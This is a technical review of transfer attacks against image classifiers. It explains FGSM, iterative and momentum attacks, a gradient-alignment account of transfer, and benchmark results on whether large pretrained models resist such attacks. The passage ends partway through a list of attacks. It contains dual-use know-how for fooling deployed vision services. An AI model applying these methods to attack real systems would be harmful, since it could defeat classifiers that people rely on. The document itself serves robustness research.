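# Transfer attacks against foundation-scale pretrained image classifiers

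## How transfer attacks work and why a large classifier might resist them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "goldfish" or "school bus", to a picture. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually by amounts a person would hardly notice, so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. The most direct way to make one is a white-box attack, in which the attacker uses the classifier's own weights to work out which change to each pixel most increases the classifier's error. Many commercial classifiers run behind a web service that keeps the weights private, which would seem to rule out this kind of attack.

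A transfer attack gets around that. The attacker downloads another classifier, makes the adversarial image on it, and submits the result to the classifier they want to fool. The downloaded model is the surrogate (some papers write "source" or "substitute"), and the model under attack is the target (or "victim"). This often works, though there is no obvious reason why it should. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, remarked that models with different architectures, or with no training images in common, often misclassify the same adversarial image. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested this on five networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They started from 100 pictures that all five networks labelled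 correctly. After an attack on one network, the other four still labelled between 5% and 39% of the pictures correctly. The team also sent images to Clarifai.com, a commercial service, without knowing anything about its model or training data. The service gave unrelated labels to 76% of the images they had made on four networks at once.

Those five networks had between roughly 7 million and 138 million parameters. Image classifiers have since passed a billion, and the largest learn from hundreds of millions or billions of web images (web-scale pretraining) before they are adapted to ImageNet. It is hard to tell whether these foundation-scale classifiers resist adversarial images made on ordinary ImageNet models, because a low success rate can have several causes, including a weak attack.

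### Making the image

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any one of these numbers may change. In a standard image file each number runs from 0 to 255, so with ε = 8/255 each number can move up or down by up to 8, about 3% of the range. Transfer studies often allow 16/255.

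The basic attack goes like this:

1. Start from a picture x with correct label y.
2. Run the current picture through the surrogate and compute the loss, a number near zero when the surrogate gives the right label a high probability and larger as that probability falls.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture: one number per pixel value, giving how fast the loss would rise if that value went up slightly.
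4. Throw away the sizes and keep the signs.
5. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
6. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or left the valid range.
7. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then send the picture to the target.

In symbols, with L_s for the surrogate's loss and k counting the steps:

x_{k+1} = clip( x_k + α · sign(∇L_s(x_k, y)) )

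The attacker can keep only the signs of the gradient because the limit ε applies to each pixel value separately, so changing one value by the full amount doesn't reduce how much the others can change. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the one-step version, with α = ε, as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The repeated version is called I-FGSM, and projected gradient descent (PGD) is closely related.

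Two additions turn up in nearly every later attack. Momentum, from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, adds a running total of past gradients to the current one, so that the steps keep a steadier direction and are less likely to end in a spot that fools only the surrogate. Averaging over altered copies computes the gradient on several resized, shifted or rescaled versions of the picture, which favours perturbations that don't depend on the surrogate's exact response to one arrangement of pixels. (The benchmark TA-Bench combines several such additions in one attack.)

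A benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, shows how much these choices matter. They made adversarial images on a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, with ε = 16/255 and a default of ten steps for the iterative attacks. The table gives the percentage of images that each model misclassified. GRA is a more recent attack that also uses gradients from points near the current image. All of the targets have far fewer than a billion parameters.

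| Attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 |

Repeating the step makes the attack nearly perfect against the surrogate but less effective against every other model. With the same surrogate and budget, GRA fools the Vision Transformer (last column) on almost half the images, whereas testing with I-FGSM alone would suggest that the model is nearly immune.

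More computation does not always make a transfer attack stronger. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* that momentum attacks level off within ten steps and sometimes get worse after that. However, increasing the number of altered copies from one to five and then to twenty improved all five of the copy-based methods they compared.

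### Counting successes

Studies mostly report either accuracy under attack, which is the share of attacked images that the target still labels correctly, or attack success rate, which is the share of images that the target labeled correctly before the attack but mislabels after it. A more resistant model has a higher accuracy under attack and a lower attack success rate.

Attack success rate and accuracy under attack can give different comparisons of the same two models. Suppose one target labels 76% of clean pictures correctly and another 88%, and an attack causes each to mislabel a quarter of the pictures it had labeled correctly. The attack success rate is 25% for both, but accuracy under attack is 57% for the first and 66% for the second. This nine-point gap comes entirely from the second target's higher accuracy on clean pictures. Large pretrained models usually have higher clean accuracy,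 so accuracy under attack tends to overstate their resistance to attacks.

Many studies avoid the problem by attacking only images that every model classifies correctly before the attack, so the two measures add up to 100%. Dong and colleagues used 1,000 such images and Zhao and colleagues used 5,000. Other definitions of success differ. Wang and colleagues count every adversarial image that the target misclassifies, even if it would also have misclassified the clean version. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a "fooling rate" that excludes images that failed to fool the surrogate, which will usually give a higher figure. Success rates from different papers can therefore rarely be compared directly, even at the same ε.

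### The first-order account

Why should a perturbation made on one model raise the loss of another? A short calculation gives most of the answer. Let g_t be the gradient of the target's loss at the original picture and g_s the gradient of the surrogate's. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss changes by approximately g_t · δ, where the dot means: multiply pixel value by pixel value and add everything up. The one-step attack uses δ = ε · sign(g_s), so

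rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · g_t · sign(g_s).

If the surrogate and the target were the same model, every sign would match, every product would be positive, and the sum would equal the sum of the absolute values of g_t. Write that sum as ‖g_t‖₁. No other choice of signs can do better. Dividing by it and multiplying it back in gives

rise ≈ ε · ‖g_t‖₁ · A, where A = g_t · sign(g_s) / ‖g_t‖₁.

A is the alignment between the two models and ranges from −1 to 1. It equals the share of the target's gradient on pixels where the two models' gradients have the same sign, minus the share on pixels where the signs differ.

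For a four-pixel image with g_t = (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3), the absolute values of the entries add up to 1. If the surrogate's signs are (+, −, −, +), the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the transferred perturbation raises the loss by 80% as much as a white-box attack would. If the signs are (+, +, −, −), the sum is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the loss falls and the target becomes slightly more confident in the right answer.

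Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived the general version in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. When the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, rather than each pixel separately, the alignment term becomes the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients. In tests on handwritten digits and Android malware, attacks built on surrogates whose gradients aligned better with the target's did damage closer to that of a white-box attack. The classifiers were small (support vector machines, logistic regression, neural networks with two hidden layers), so the results support the mechanism but provide little evidence about the size of the effect in modern image models.

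With 150,528 values instead of four, the sum ‖g_t‖₁ can be large even when each entry is tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain adversarial images, arguing that many changes, each too small to matter alone, add up to a big change in the output. It also means A can be far below 0.8. If a white-box attack can fool a target with a budget of 0.5/255, then at 16/255, thirty-two times as much, the linear account requires an alignment of only about 0.03.

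Liu and colleagues measured the angles between the gradients of their five ImageNet networks and found them almost perpendicular, with cosines near zero, even though adversarial images transferred well between the networks. They took this as evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' view that transfer happens because perturbations line up closely with what different models have learned. Liu and colleagues pointed instead to the decision boundaries (the surfaces where the predicted label changes), which lay close together across models in the slice of image space they plotted. But in so many dimensions, cosines near zero still leave room for a small positive alignment, and Goodfellow and colleagues had noted that a positive dot product and a large enough ε suffice for transfer. The result does show that gradients at the clean image alone are a weak guide to what happens at a budget of 16/255.

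### Robust, or merely different

A rise in loss only matters if it is enough to change the label. Call the rise that the target can absorb before that happens its margin, m. The attack then succeeds, roughly, when

ε · ‖g_t‖₁ · A > m.

So a target can resist a transfer attack because its margin is wide, its gradient is small, or its alignment with the surrogate, A, is low. In a white-box attack, A equals 1 by construction, so only a wide margin or a small gradient helps. A model protected only by low alignment is not robust in the usual sense, because its protection depends on which surrogate the attacker uses.

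There is decent evidence that gradient size matters. Demontis and colleagues trained each type of classifier with strong and with weak regularization, which penalises complicated solutions during training. The weakly regularized versions had larger gradients, and white-box attacks fooled them more easily. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) reports a similar pattern for ResNets, VGG-16 and Inception V3 under nine attack methods, with adversarial images transferring better when they had larger gradients on the target. This evidence probably doesn't give us reason to expect bigger models to be more vulnerable. In the digit and malware experiments, "complexity" mostly meant weak regularization, not parameter count. Demontis and colleagues also warn against comparing gradient sizes across different learning algorithms, which makes it hard to compare a convolutional network with a transformer.

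A small gradient at the clean image can also be misleading. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the network's final scores as the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. A classifier that assigns the correct label a probability of 99.99% therefore starts with a gradient close to zero simply because it is confident. The gradient can grow quickly once the first few steps of the attack reduce that confidence, so it has to stay small throughout the attack to protect the classifier.

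*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the clearest evidence that gradient alignment alone can strongly affect whether attacks transfer. The experiment used sixteen pairs of LeNets, small networks that read handwritten digits, all with the same architecture and training data. Training pushed the two members' gradients to be parallel in eight pairs and perpendicular in the other eight. The median transfer success rate was about 92% in the parallel pairs and about 17% in the perpendicular ones. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) applies the idea as a defence and reports less transfer between models with dissimilar gradients on CIFAR-10 (a set of small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet.

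A ResNet-50 surrogate and a billion-parameter transformer target differ in almost everything, so their gradients probably align less well than those of two ResNets. A low attack success rate might reflect the target's wide margin and flat loss, or only the attacker's choice of surrogate. Attackers can choose another surrogate, particularly since many large pretrained backbones (the part of a model below its final classification layer) are free to download. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that even narrowly tailored perturbations transfer when surrogate and target have learned highly similar features, as can happen with closely related architectures. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can't count on that similarity, so the paper recommends adversarially trained surrogates (models trained on adversarial images), because perturbations made with them disturb more general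 features.

Two checks help to tell whether a classifier resists transferred images because it is robust or only because it differs from the surrogate. One is to repeat the attack with surrogates closer to the target. The other is to run a white-box attack on the target itself, which on the linear account gives an upper limit on the damage any transferred image can do. In practice, the limit holds only if the white-box attack finds the worst perturbation, and sometimes it doesn't. Zhao and colleagues point to DiffPure, a defence that cleans incoming images with a generative model before classifying them. Its reported white-box robustness was high, yet some transferred images still fooled it. According to Demontis and colleagues, this can happen because an attacker can find a better perturbation using a surrogate with a smoother loss than using the target's own rugged loss.

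### Where the linear account breaks down

Everything above treats the target's loss as linear around the picture. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this on small networks. They followed the straight line from a clean picture to its FGSM version and computed exactly where the network changes from one linear piece to the next. The line crossed many pieces, more than a line of the same length in a random direction. On average, the gradient along the line differed from the starting gradient by more than 250%. This is strong evidence against the claim that networks are linear near a picture. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the starting gradient points in a useful direction, since FGSM does fool networks.

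The curvature becomes apparent when the perturbation budget ε is large. Dong and colleagues raised ε from 1/255 to 40/255 on Inception v3 and found that, past some point, a bigger single step fooled the network less often, although under the linear formula damage grows in proportion to ε. At 16/255, one step fooled it 72.3% of the time and ten small steps fooled it 100% of the time. Liu and colleagues saw the gradient's direction change dramatically at larger distortions. In their plots, even moving against the gradient, which should make the right label more probable, left the correct region sooner than moving in a random direction.

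Multi-step attacks need a different sum. If the steps are small, the rise in the target's loss is approximately

α · [ g_t(x_0) · sign(g_s(x_0)) + g_t(x_1) · sign(g_s(x_1)) + … ],

with both gradients computed afresh at each point on the path (and ignoring the clipping). The alignment at the clean picture fixes only the first term. Li and colleagues tracked what happens to the later ones, using ten pairs of VGG-19 networks. After some initial steps the two gradients drifted apart, and they kept drifting.

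Their explanation is that the attack optimises against the surrogate, so the surrogate's predictions go wrong sooner than the target's. The loss gradient depends on those predictions, so the two models' gradients diverge, the next step works less well on the target, and the gap widens. Transfer improved markedly when the researchers substituted the target's predictions into the surrogate's gradient, and it also improved when they substituted the target's pattern of active units. This fits the table above, where ten steps of I-FGSM did worse than a single step on every model except the surrogate. It also means that gradient alignment depends partly on the attack. A better method keeps the gradients aligned for longer, so a target that resisted attacks because of misalignment loses some of that resistance.

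### The models, and why their properties travel together

Three architectures (ResNet, Vision Transformer and ConvNeXt) and two training methods (CLIP and DINOv2) recur in this literature. The largest CLIP and DINOv2 image encoders are Vision Transformers.

| Name | Parameters (image part) | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet (2015) | 26 million (ResNet-50) to 60 million (ResNet-152) | 1.3 million (ImageNet-1K) |
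| Vision Transformer, ViT (2020) | 86 million (Base), about 300 million (Large), 632 million (Huge); later 1.8 billion (ViT-G) | 14 million (ImageNet-21K) or 300 million (Google's private JFT); about 3 billion for ViT-G |
| ConvNeXt (2022) | 29 million to 350 million | 1.3 million or 14 million (ImageNet-1K or 21K) |
| CLIP (2021) | about 300 million for OpenAI's largest ViT; up to 1.8 billion in the open reproduction OpenCLIP | 400 million image–caption pairs; about 2 billion for OpenCLIP's largest |
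| DINOv2 (2023) | 21 million to 1.1 billion | 142 million |

A ResNet slides small filters across the picture, layer after layer, with shortcuts that let information skip layers. A Vision Transformer cuts the picture into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and lets every patch exchange information with every other. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network like ResNet but takes many of its design details from transformers. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, so it can classify a picture without further training by checking which class name fits best (zero-shot classification). DINOv2 is trained on pictures alone to give consistent outputs for different crops of the same picture, and it needs an added classification layer to label pictures.

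Only the largest of these count as foundation-scale, if that means about a billion parameters and hundreds of millions of training images. ViT-G and the largest OpenCLIP encoders clearly qualify. DINOv2's largest model has enough parameters, but its training set is at the low end of that range.

Big models, big datasets and transformers arrive together for practical reasons. A large network trained on a small dataset tends to memorise it. When trained only on ImageNet-1K, the first Vision Transformers did worse than comparable ResNets, and the Large version did worse than the Base. The transformers pulled ahead once they had more data. Developers have little reason to pay for training a billion parameters on 1.3 million pictures if a smaller model would do better, or to stop at 26 million parameters if they have two billion pictures. Web pictures also lack ImageNet's labels, so developers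 tend to train on captions or use self-supervision, which changes the training objective as well.

OpenCLIP's largest encoder has about seventy times as many parameters as ResNet-50 and was trained on more than a thousand times as many images. The two models also differ in architecture and training objective, and if the surrogate is another ResNet, it is probably less aligned with the OpenCLIP encoder than with ResNet-50. Any of these differences could explain a difference in attack success rate between the two.

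Some releases allow narrower comparisons. ConvNeXt comes in identical sizes trained with and without the larger ImageNet, which isolates the effect of data up to 14 million images. OpenAI published ResNet versions of CLIP trained on the same 400 million image-text pairs as the transformer versions, which comes close to isolating the effect of architecture. Where no such matched models exist, researchers can only collect many models and try to separate the influences statistically. One study does this by fitting trends in size and data across thirty-six models.

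## Early experiments on model size and pretraining data, 2018 to 2021

In 2018, most public image classifiers were trained only on ImageNet-1K, so researchers comparing them had little choice about training data. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested 18 such networks from seven architecture families, ranging from a MobileNet with 0.5 million parameters to VGG-19 with 144 million. They made adversarial images on each network and tried them on the other 17, for a total of 306 surrogate-target pairs.

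Adversarial images transferred mostly within architecture families. Images made with I-FGSM on one ResNet fooled the other ResNets nearly every time, whatever their depth, and the same was true of DenseNets and VGGs. Success across families was often much lower, except that images made on VGG networks transferred well to all the other families. The perturbation budgets were very large, between about 25/255 and 77/255, so small perturbations can't explain the low success rates across families.

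Su and colleagues also concluded that architecture matters more than size, but that conclusion comes from white-box attacks, not from transfer. For each network they searched for the smallest change that would turn the right label into a randomly chosen wrong one. Networks from one family needed similar changes despite their different depths. For the networks with the best trade-off between accuracy and robustness, the results fell close to a line:

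smallest change ≈ 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(error rate),

where pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the error rate is the share of clean pictures that the network mislabels. AlexNet and ResNet-152 both have about 60 million parameters. On this line AlexNet, with 43% errors, needs a change of 0.038, and ResNet-152, with 22% errors, needs only 0.018.

The formula can't hold for large pretrained classifiers. It implies that they are the most vulnerable because they make the fewest errors, but its line reaches zero at an error rate of about 12%. A Vision Transformer pretrained on Google's JFT-300M later got slightly below that rate, so the formula implies that it would misclassify unaltered images.

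### Crossing size with pretraining data

The developers of the Vision Transformer and Google's Big Transfer (BiT) ResNets had pretrained each architecture several times on datasets of different sizes, which made a better design possible. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) collected these models in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. The transformers were the Base, Large and Huge sizes (ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H), the last with 632 million parameters. The five ResNets ranged from 23 million parameters to 965 million in ResNet-152x4, where "x4" means four times the usual number of channels in each layer. Every model except ViT-H came in three versions, pretrained on ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-21K or the 300 million images of JFT-300M, and ViT-H came only in the last two. The developers then fine-tuned the models on ImageNet-1K. ResNet-152x4 pretrained on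 JFT-300M is about as close to a foundation-scale classifier as anything in this early work.

Crossing model size with pretraining data lets a researcher change one and hold the other fixed. The team tested its models on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that other researchers had picked because a ResNet-50 mislabels them. The smallest ResNet, pretrained on ImageNet-1K, labelled 4% of them correctly, and the largest, pretrained on JFT-300M, labelled 51% correctly. Comparing only those two models would not separate the effect of size from that of data. The largest ResNet with ImageNet-1K reached 12%, and the smallest with JFT-300M reached 11%, so most of the gain needed both a larger model and more data.

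Bhojanapalli and colleagues perturbed 1,000 ImageNet validation images by at most one grey level (ε = 1/255). Their main attack was PGD with eight steps of an eighth of a grey level each, and they also ran one-step FGSM. They did not attack ViT-H because it takes images at a different resolution, so the largest transformer they attacked had 307 million parameters.

### White-box results: gains that level off

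The table gives percent accuracy under white-box PGD. The number after the slash in a transformer's name is its patch width in pixels.

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 14.3 | 10.3 | 5.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 86 million | 17.2 | 15.9 | 9.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 13.0 | 16.2 | 19.7 |
| ViT-L/32 | 307 million | 16.0 | 24.7 | 17.6 |
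| ResNet-101x1 | 45 million | 2.0 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| ResNet-50x3 | 207 million | 4.8 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| ResNet-101x3 | 401 million | 7.3 | 14.4 | 19.5 |
| ResNet-152x4 | 965 million | 10.5 | 13.9 | 17.9 |

The team reported that larger models and larger pretraining sets tend to give more robustness, with diminishing returns from size past 300 million parameters among the JFT-300M models. The results do show this levelling-off, but the evidence comes from only two ResNets, the only models attacked that were larger than ViT-L. ResNet-152x4 trails ResNet-101x3 by 1.6 points, or 16 images, which could easily be chance. With ImageNet-1K pretraining, the ResNets kept improving up to 965 million parameters.

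The claim about data has weaker support. All four ResNets and both ViT-L models did better with JFT-300M than with ImageNet-1K, though ViT-L/32 improved only slightly. Both ViT-B models did clearly worse. ViT-B/16 fell from 14.3% to 5.4%, even though its accuracy on clean images rose from 77.8% to 85.6%.

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, found no benefit from more pretraining data. They tested a ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters, pretrained on 940 million web images. Under white-box PGD with ε = 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, its accuracy was 24.7%, against 28.2% for a network of similar size trained only on ImageNet-1K. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, the accuracies were 8.1% and 13.2% respectively. Model size doesn't easily explain the disagreement with the table. The ViT-B results suggest that small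 models can't turn more data into robustness, but ResNet-101x1 isn't much bigger than a ResNet-50, and it did gain. The 940-million-image model also had a different training recipe, partly based on noisy web labels, so the disagreement may have nothing to do with the number of images.

### The transfer test

To measure transfer, Bhojanapalli and colleagues paired each of four transformers with a ResNet and tested each model on adversarial images generated from its partner. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on its partner's PGD images.

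| Target | Surrogate | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101x1 | ViT-B/16 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50x3 | ViT-B/32 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-101x3 | ViT-L/16 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-152x4 | ViT-L/32 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | ResNet-101x1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | ResNet-50x3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | ResNet-101x3 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
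| ViT-L/32 | ResNet-152x4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

Adversarial images made on ViT-L/32 lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-152x4 pretrained on JFT-300M by 0.7 points, and images made on that ResNet lowered ViT-L/32's accuracy by 0.2 points. On 1,000 images, these are net losses of seven and two correct classifications. A white-box attack with the same budget lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 68 points. The team also plotted the perturbations and found that those for transformers lined up with the patch borders, while those for ResNets had no such pattern. They concluded that the best perturbations for the two kinds of model are very different and do not transfer.

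More pretraining data did not reduce the average loss for the ResNets, which was 1.5 points with ImageNet-1K, 1.2 with ImageNet-21K and 1.7 with JFT-300M. For the transformers, the average loss fell from 0.8 points with ImageNet-1K to about 0.4 with either of the larger sets, but under FGSM it was 0.9 points with ImageNet-1K and 1.0 with JFT-300M. These losses are too small to support any ranking of the pretraining sets.

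The effect of size is harder to judge here than in the white-box test, because the surrogate changes with the target. The largest ResNet lost the least accuracy in every column, but this may reflect its surrogate, ViT-L/32, rather than its size. In every column, attacks made on transformers with 32-pixel patches reduced accuracy less on average than attacks made on those with 16-pixel patches. ResNet-101x3 has nearly twice the parameters of ResNet-50x3 but lost more accuracy in two of the three columns.

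Another gap is that the surrogate and target always shared a pretraining set, so nobody attacked a JFT-300M model with adversarial images made on an ordinary ImageNet-1K model. ARES-Bench, a later benchmark, also compared the same architecture with and without extra pretraining data.

### A budget of one grey level

One grey level is the smallest change that a standard image file can store. It is an eighth of the 8/255 budget common in later robustness tests and a sixteenth of the 16/255 common in transfer studies. So small a budget suits white-box attacks, where it already destroys most of a model's accuracy and a larger one would leave nothing to compare, but in transfer attacks it hides almost all differences between models.

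Under the linear account, a transferred perturbation with alignment A does about as much damage as a white-box perturbation with A times the budget. If A is 0.05, a transferred image at 1/255 is equivalent to a white-box attack of 0.05 grey levels, which would probably change few labels. At 16/255, it is equivalent to an attack of 0.8 grey levels, slightly weaker than the one that brought ResNet-152x4 down to 17.9%. The same pair of models could therefore show almost no transfer at 1/255 and a lot at 16/255.

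PGD was also a poor choice for transfer. It used neither momentum nor averaging over altered copies of the image. It took eight steps of an eighth of a grey level each, so it changed a pixel value by the full budget only if all eight steps went in the same direction. FGSM always uses the full budget, which may partly explain why it did more damage than PGD in 18 of the team's 24 transfer comparisons, even though PGD was a much stronger white-box attack.

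Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, ran a similar test with ε = 0.062, or about 16/255. Their targets included BiT ResNets and Vision Transformers, both pretrained on ImageNet-21K. For each pair of models they took 1,000 images that both labelled correctly and tried FGSM, PGD and momentum. The two studies overlap on one kind of pair, a ViT-L surrogate against ResNet-152x4 with ImageNet-21K pretraining. At one grey level, PGD cost the ResNet 0.6 points. At 16/255, ten-step PGD fooled it on 11.2% of images, and adding momentum raised that to 26.9%. (The surrogate had 32-pixel patches in the first case and 16-pixel patches in the others, so the match isn't perfect.)

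That rate is much higher than "do not transfer" suggests, but well below what an alignment of 0.05 would predict, so the true alignment is probably lower, or falls during the attack as Li and colleagues observed. Transfer in the opposite direction stayed low, with at most 7.6% of images made on the large ResNet fooling ViT-L.

### Small and large models under the same attack

Mahmood and colleagues also used an ordinary ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet-1K, as the surrogate against a target of nearly a billion parameters, a test missing from the 2021 Google study. Two of their targets, BiT-50x1 and BiT-152x4, share a training recipe and pretraining set, but BiT-152x4 is forty times as large. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

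| Attack on ResNet-50 | BiT-50x1 (23 million parameters) | BiT-152x4 (965 million) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.2 | 7.3 |
| FGSM | 38.4 | 20.8 |
| Momentum | 55.3 | 24.4 |

This is probably the best early evidence that model size affects transfer, since the surrogate, budget and pretraining data stay the same. The larger model did better under all three attacks. A ResNet-152 surrogate gave nearly the same results (54.1% and 26.8%), so the advantage does not come from BiT-50x1 having the same depth as the original surrogate.

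White-box PGD at this budget reduced both models to 0% accuracy, so the transfer results do not show that the larger model is robust. At one grey level, where accuracy under white-box attack still differs between models, the ImageNet-21K column of the first table above lists 10.5% for ResNet-101x1 and 13.9% for ResNet-152x4. That difference is small compared with the gap in transfer.

Transfer between the two BiT models also suggests low alignment. Adversarial images made on the small model fooled the large one 24.9% of the time, and those made on the large model fooled the small one 28.0% of the time. Low alignment would protect both models, whereas a wide margin would protect only the large one. Images made on ResNet-50 fooled the small model readily, so the large BiT model seems to be a poor surrogate as well as a resistant target.

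Six surrogates, including transformers, ordinary ResNets and the small BiT, fooled BiT-152x4 at almost the same rate, between 24.4% and 27.4%. If protection depended on the target being unlike the surrogate, one would expect these rates to vary more. Perhaps about a quarter of the images are fragile enough that many different perturbations of this size would fool the model. Random noise with the same budget would be a useful control.

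In this study, transfer between small and large models of the same family was rarely low. Adversarial images made on ViT-B/16 fooled ViT-L/16 89.1% of the time, and those made on ViT-L/16 fooled ViT-B/16 90.9% of the time, so the larger transformer gained no advantage from having three and a half times the parameters. Higher image resolution did help. The success rate fell from 89.1% to 39.6% against a version of ViT-L/16 that takes 512-pixel images instead of 224-pixel ones. Su and colleagues had already warned that resizing an adversarial image can weaken it considerably. Larger models often take larger images, so some apparent effects of size may come from resizing.

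Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, reported that transfer within a family falls as the models grow. Their largest model was a ViT-L with 304 million parameters. The vanilla transformers were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while the convolutional networks and hybrid transformers were trained on ImageNet-1K alone, so only comparisons within a family hold the data fixed. They used FGSM and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients, and presented the results as a heatmap. They also described transfer as falling between large and small variants in either direction. This second description concerns a mismatch between surrogate and target, and does not imply that large models are safer against large surrogates. They found no matching gain against white-box attacks, which again suggests that the larger models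 were harder to attack from another model but not more robust in themselves.

Sharing the target's pretraining data may help an attacker as much as sharing its architecture. Mahmood and colleagues attacked a ViT-L/16 on CIFAR-10 using a ViT-B/32 surrogate, which they trained on 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set, with labels obtained by querying the target. The target's accuracy under attack was 92.4% when the surrogate was trained from scratch and 53.0% when it was first pretrained on ImageNet-21K, as the target had been. Part of that difference must come from the pretrained surrogate being a better classifier, since 5,000 images are very few for training a transformer from scratch. Still, the result means that low transfer from ImageNet-1K surrogates is weak evidence about an attacker who can download a pretrained surrogate.

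### Better attacks on the same models

In *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) asked whether adversarial images made on transformers transferred poorly because of weak features or a weak attack. As surrogates they used DeiT models, which are Vision Transformers with 5 million to 86 million parameters, trained only on ImageNet-1K.

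A transformer's "class token" is a list of numbers, updated at each layer, that accumulates the information used for the final prediction. The usual attack computes the loss only from the last layer's token. Naseer and colleagues fed the token from every layer into the classifier and attacked all of the resulting predictions together. Because the classifier had been trained only on the last layer's token, they also trained a small module at each layer to convert the earlier tokens into a form the classifier could use. This training took one pass through ImageNet.

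With the largest DeiT as surrogate and ε = 16/255, plain PGD fooled a BiT-style ResNet-50 on 18.7% of images. Momentum raised this to 37.0%, and randomly resizing the image at each step ("input diversity") raised it to 56.2%. Adding the team's own method brought it to 80.1%. The target was the same throughout, so poor transfer from transformer surrogates is mostly due to a weak attack.

The better attack also reversed the effect of surrogate size. With momentum alone, images crafted on the 86-million-parameter DeiT fooled a ResNet-152 slightly less often than images crafted on the 5-million-parameter one (44.7% against 45.6%). With the new method added, they fooled it much more often (70.2% against 54.0%).

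Convolutional surrogates remained poor at fooling large transformers. Against ViT-L, images made on VGG-19 succeeded 5.9% of the time with PGD and 16.9% with momentum and input diversity. MnasNet, a small convolutional network, did somewhat better with the same additions, at 25.1%. A DeiT transformer with 22 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as ViT-L, fooled ViT-L on 84.3% of images using momentum and the team's method.

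Even so, larger targets resisted the attack somewhat better than smaller ones of the same kind. With the largest DeiT as the source model, the strongest version of the attack, which included input diversity, fooled the small ViT-S on 95.3% of images and the larger ViT-L on 78.9%. Both targets have far fewer than a billion parameters, and TA-Bench later tested stronger attacks on newer and larger targets.

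## ARES-Bench: the same architectures with and without extra pretraining data

A clean test of pretraining data requires comparing two versions of one classifier, with and without the extra data, on the same adversarial images. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) includes eight such pairs in its benchmark, ARES-Bench. (This is a different Liu from the one who led the 2016 transfer study.) Of the benchmark's 55 ImageNet classifiers, 24 had ordinary training on ImageNet-1K alone, nine were pretrained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K, three had self-supervised pretraining (which needs no labels), and 19 were adversarially trained.

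The pairs include ConvNeXt and ViT in Small, Base and Large sizes, and Swin in Small and Base. Swin Large has no ImageNet-1K counterpart. Swin is a transformer in which patches exchange information mostly within small windows, so it behaves somewhat like a convolutional network.

Comparing the two models in a pair should isolate the effect of data, and comparing Small with Large at the same level of pretraining should isolate the effect of size. ARES-Bench also uses the same surrogates, including ordinary ImageNet-1K models, for every target. In the 2021 Google study, the surrogate changed with the target, and it and the target always shared a pretraining set.

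The paired models range from 21 million parameters (ViT-S) to 290 million (ViT-L). These are the benchmark's own counts, about 5% below the usual figures.

### Transfer between families

Liu and colleagues used five transfer attacks, each with 20 steps and ε = 8/255:

- MIM is the momentum attack from 2017.
- DIM randomly resizes and crops the picture at most steps.
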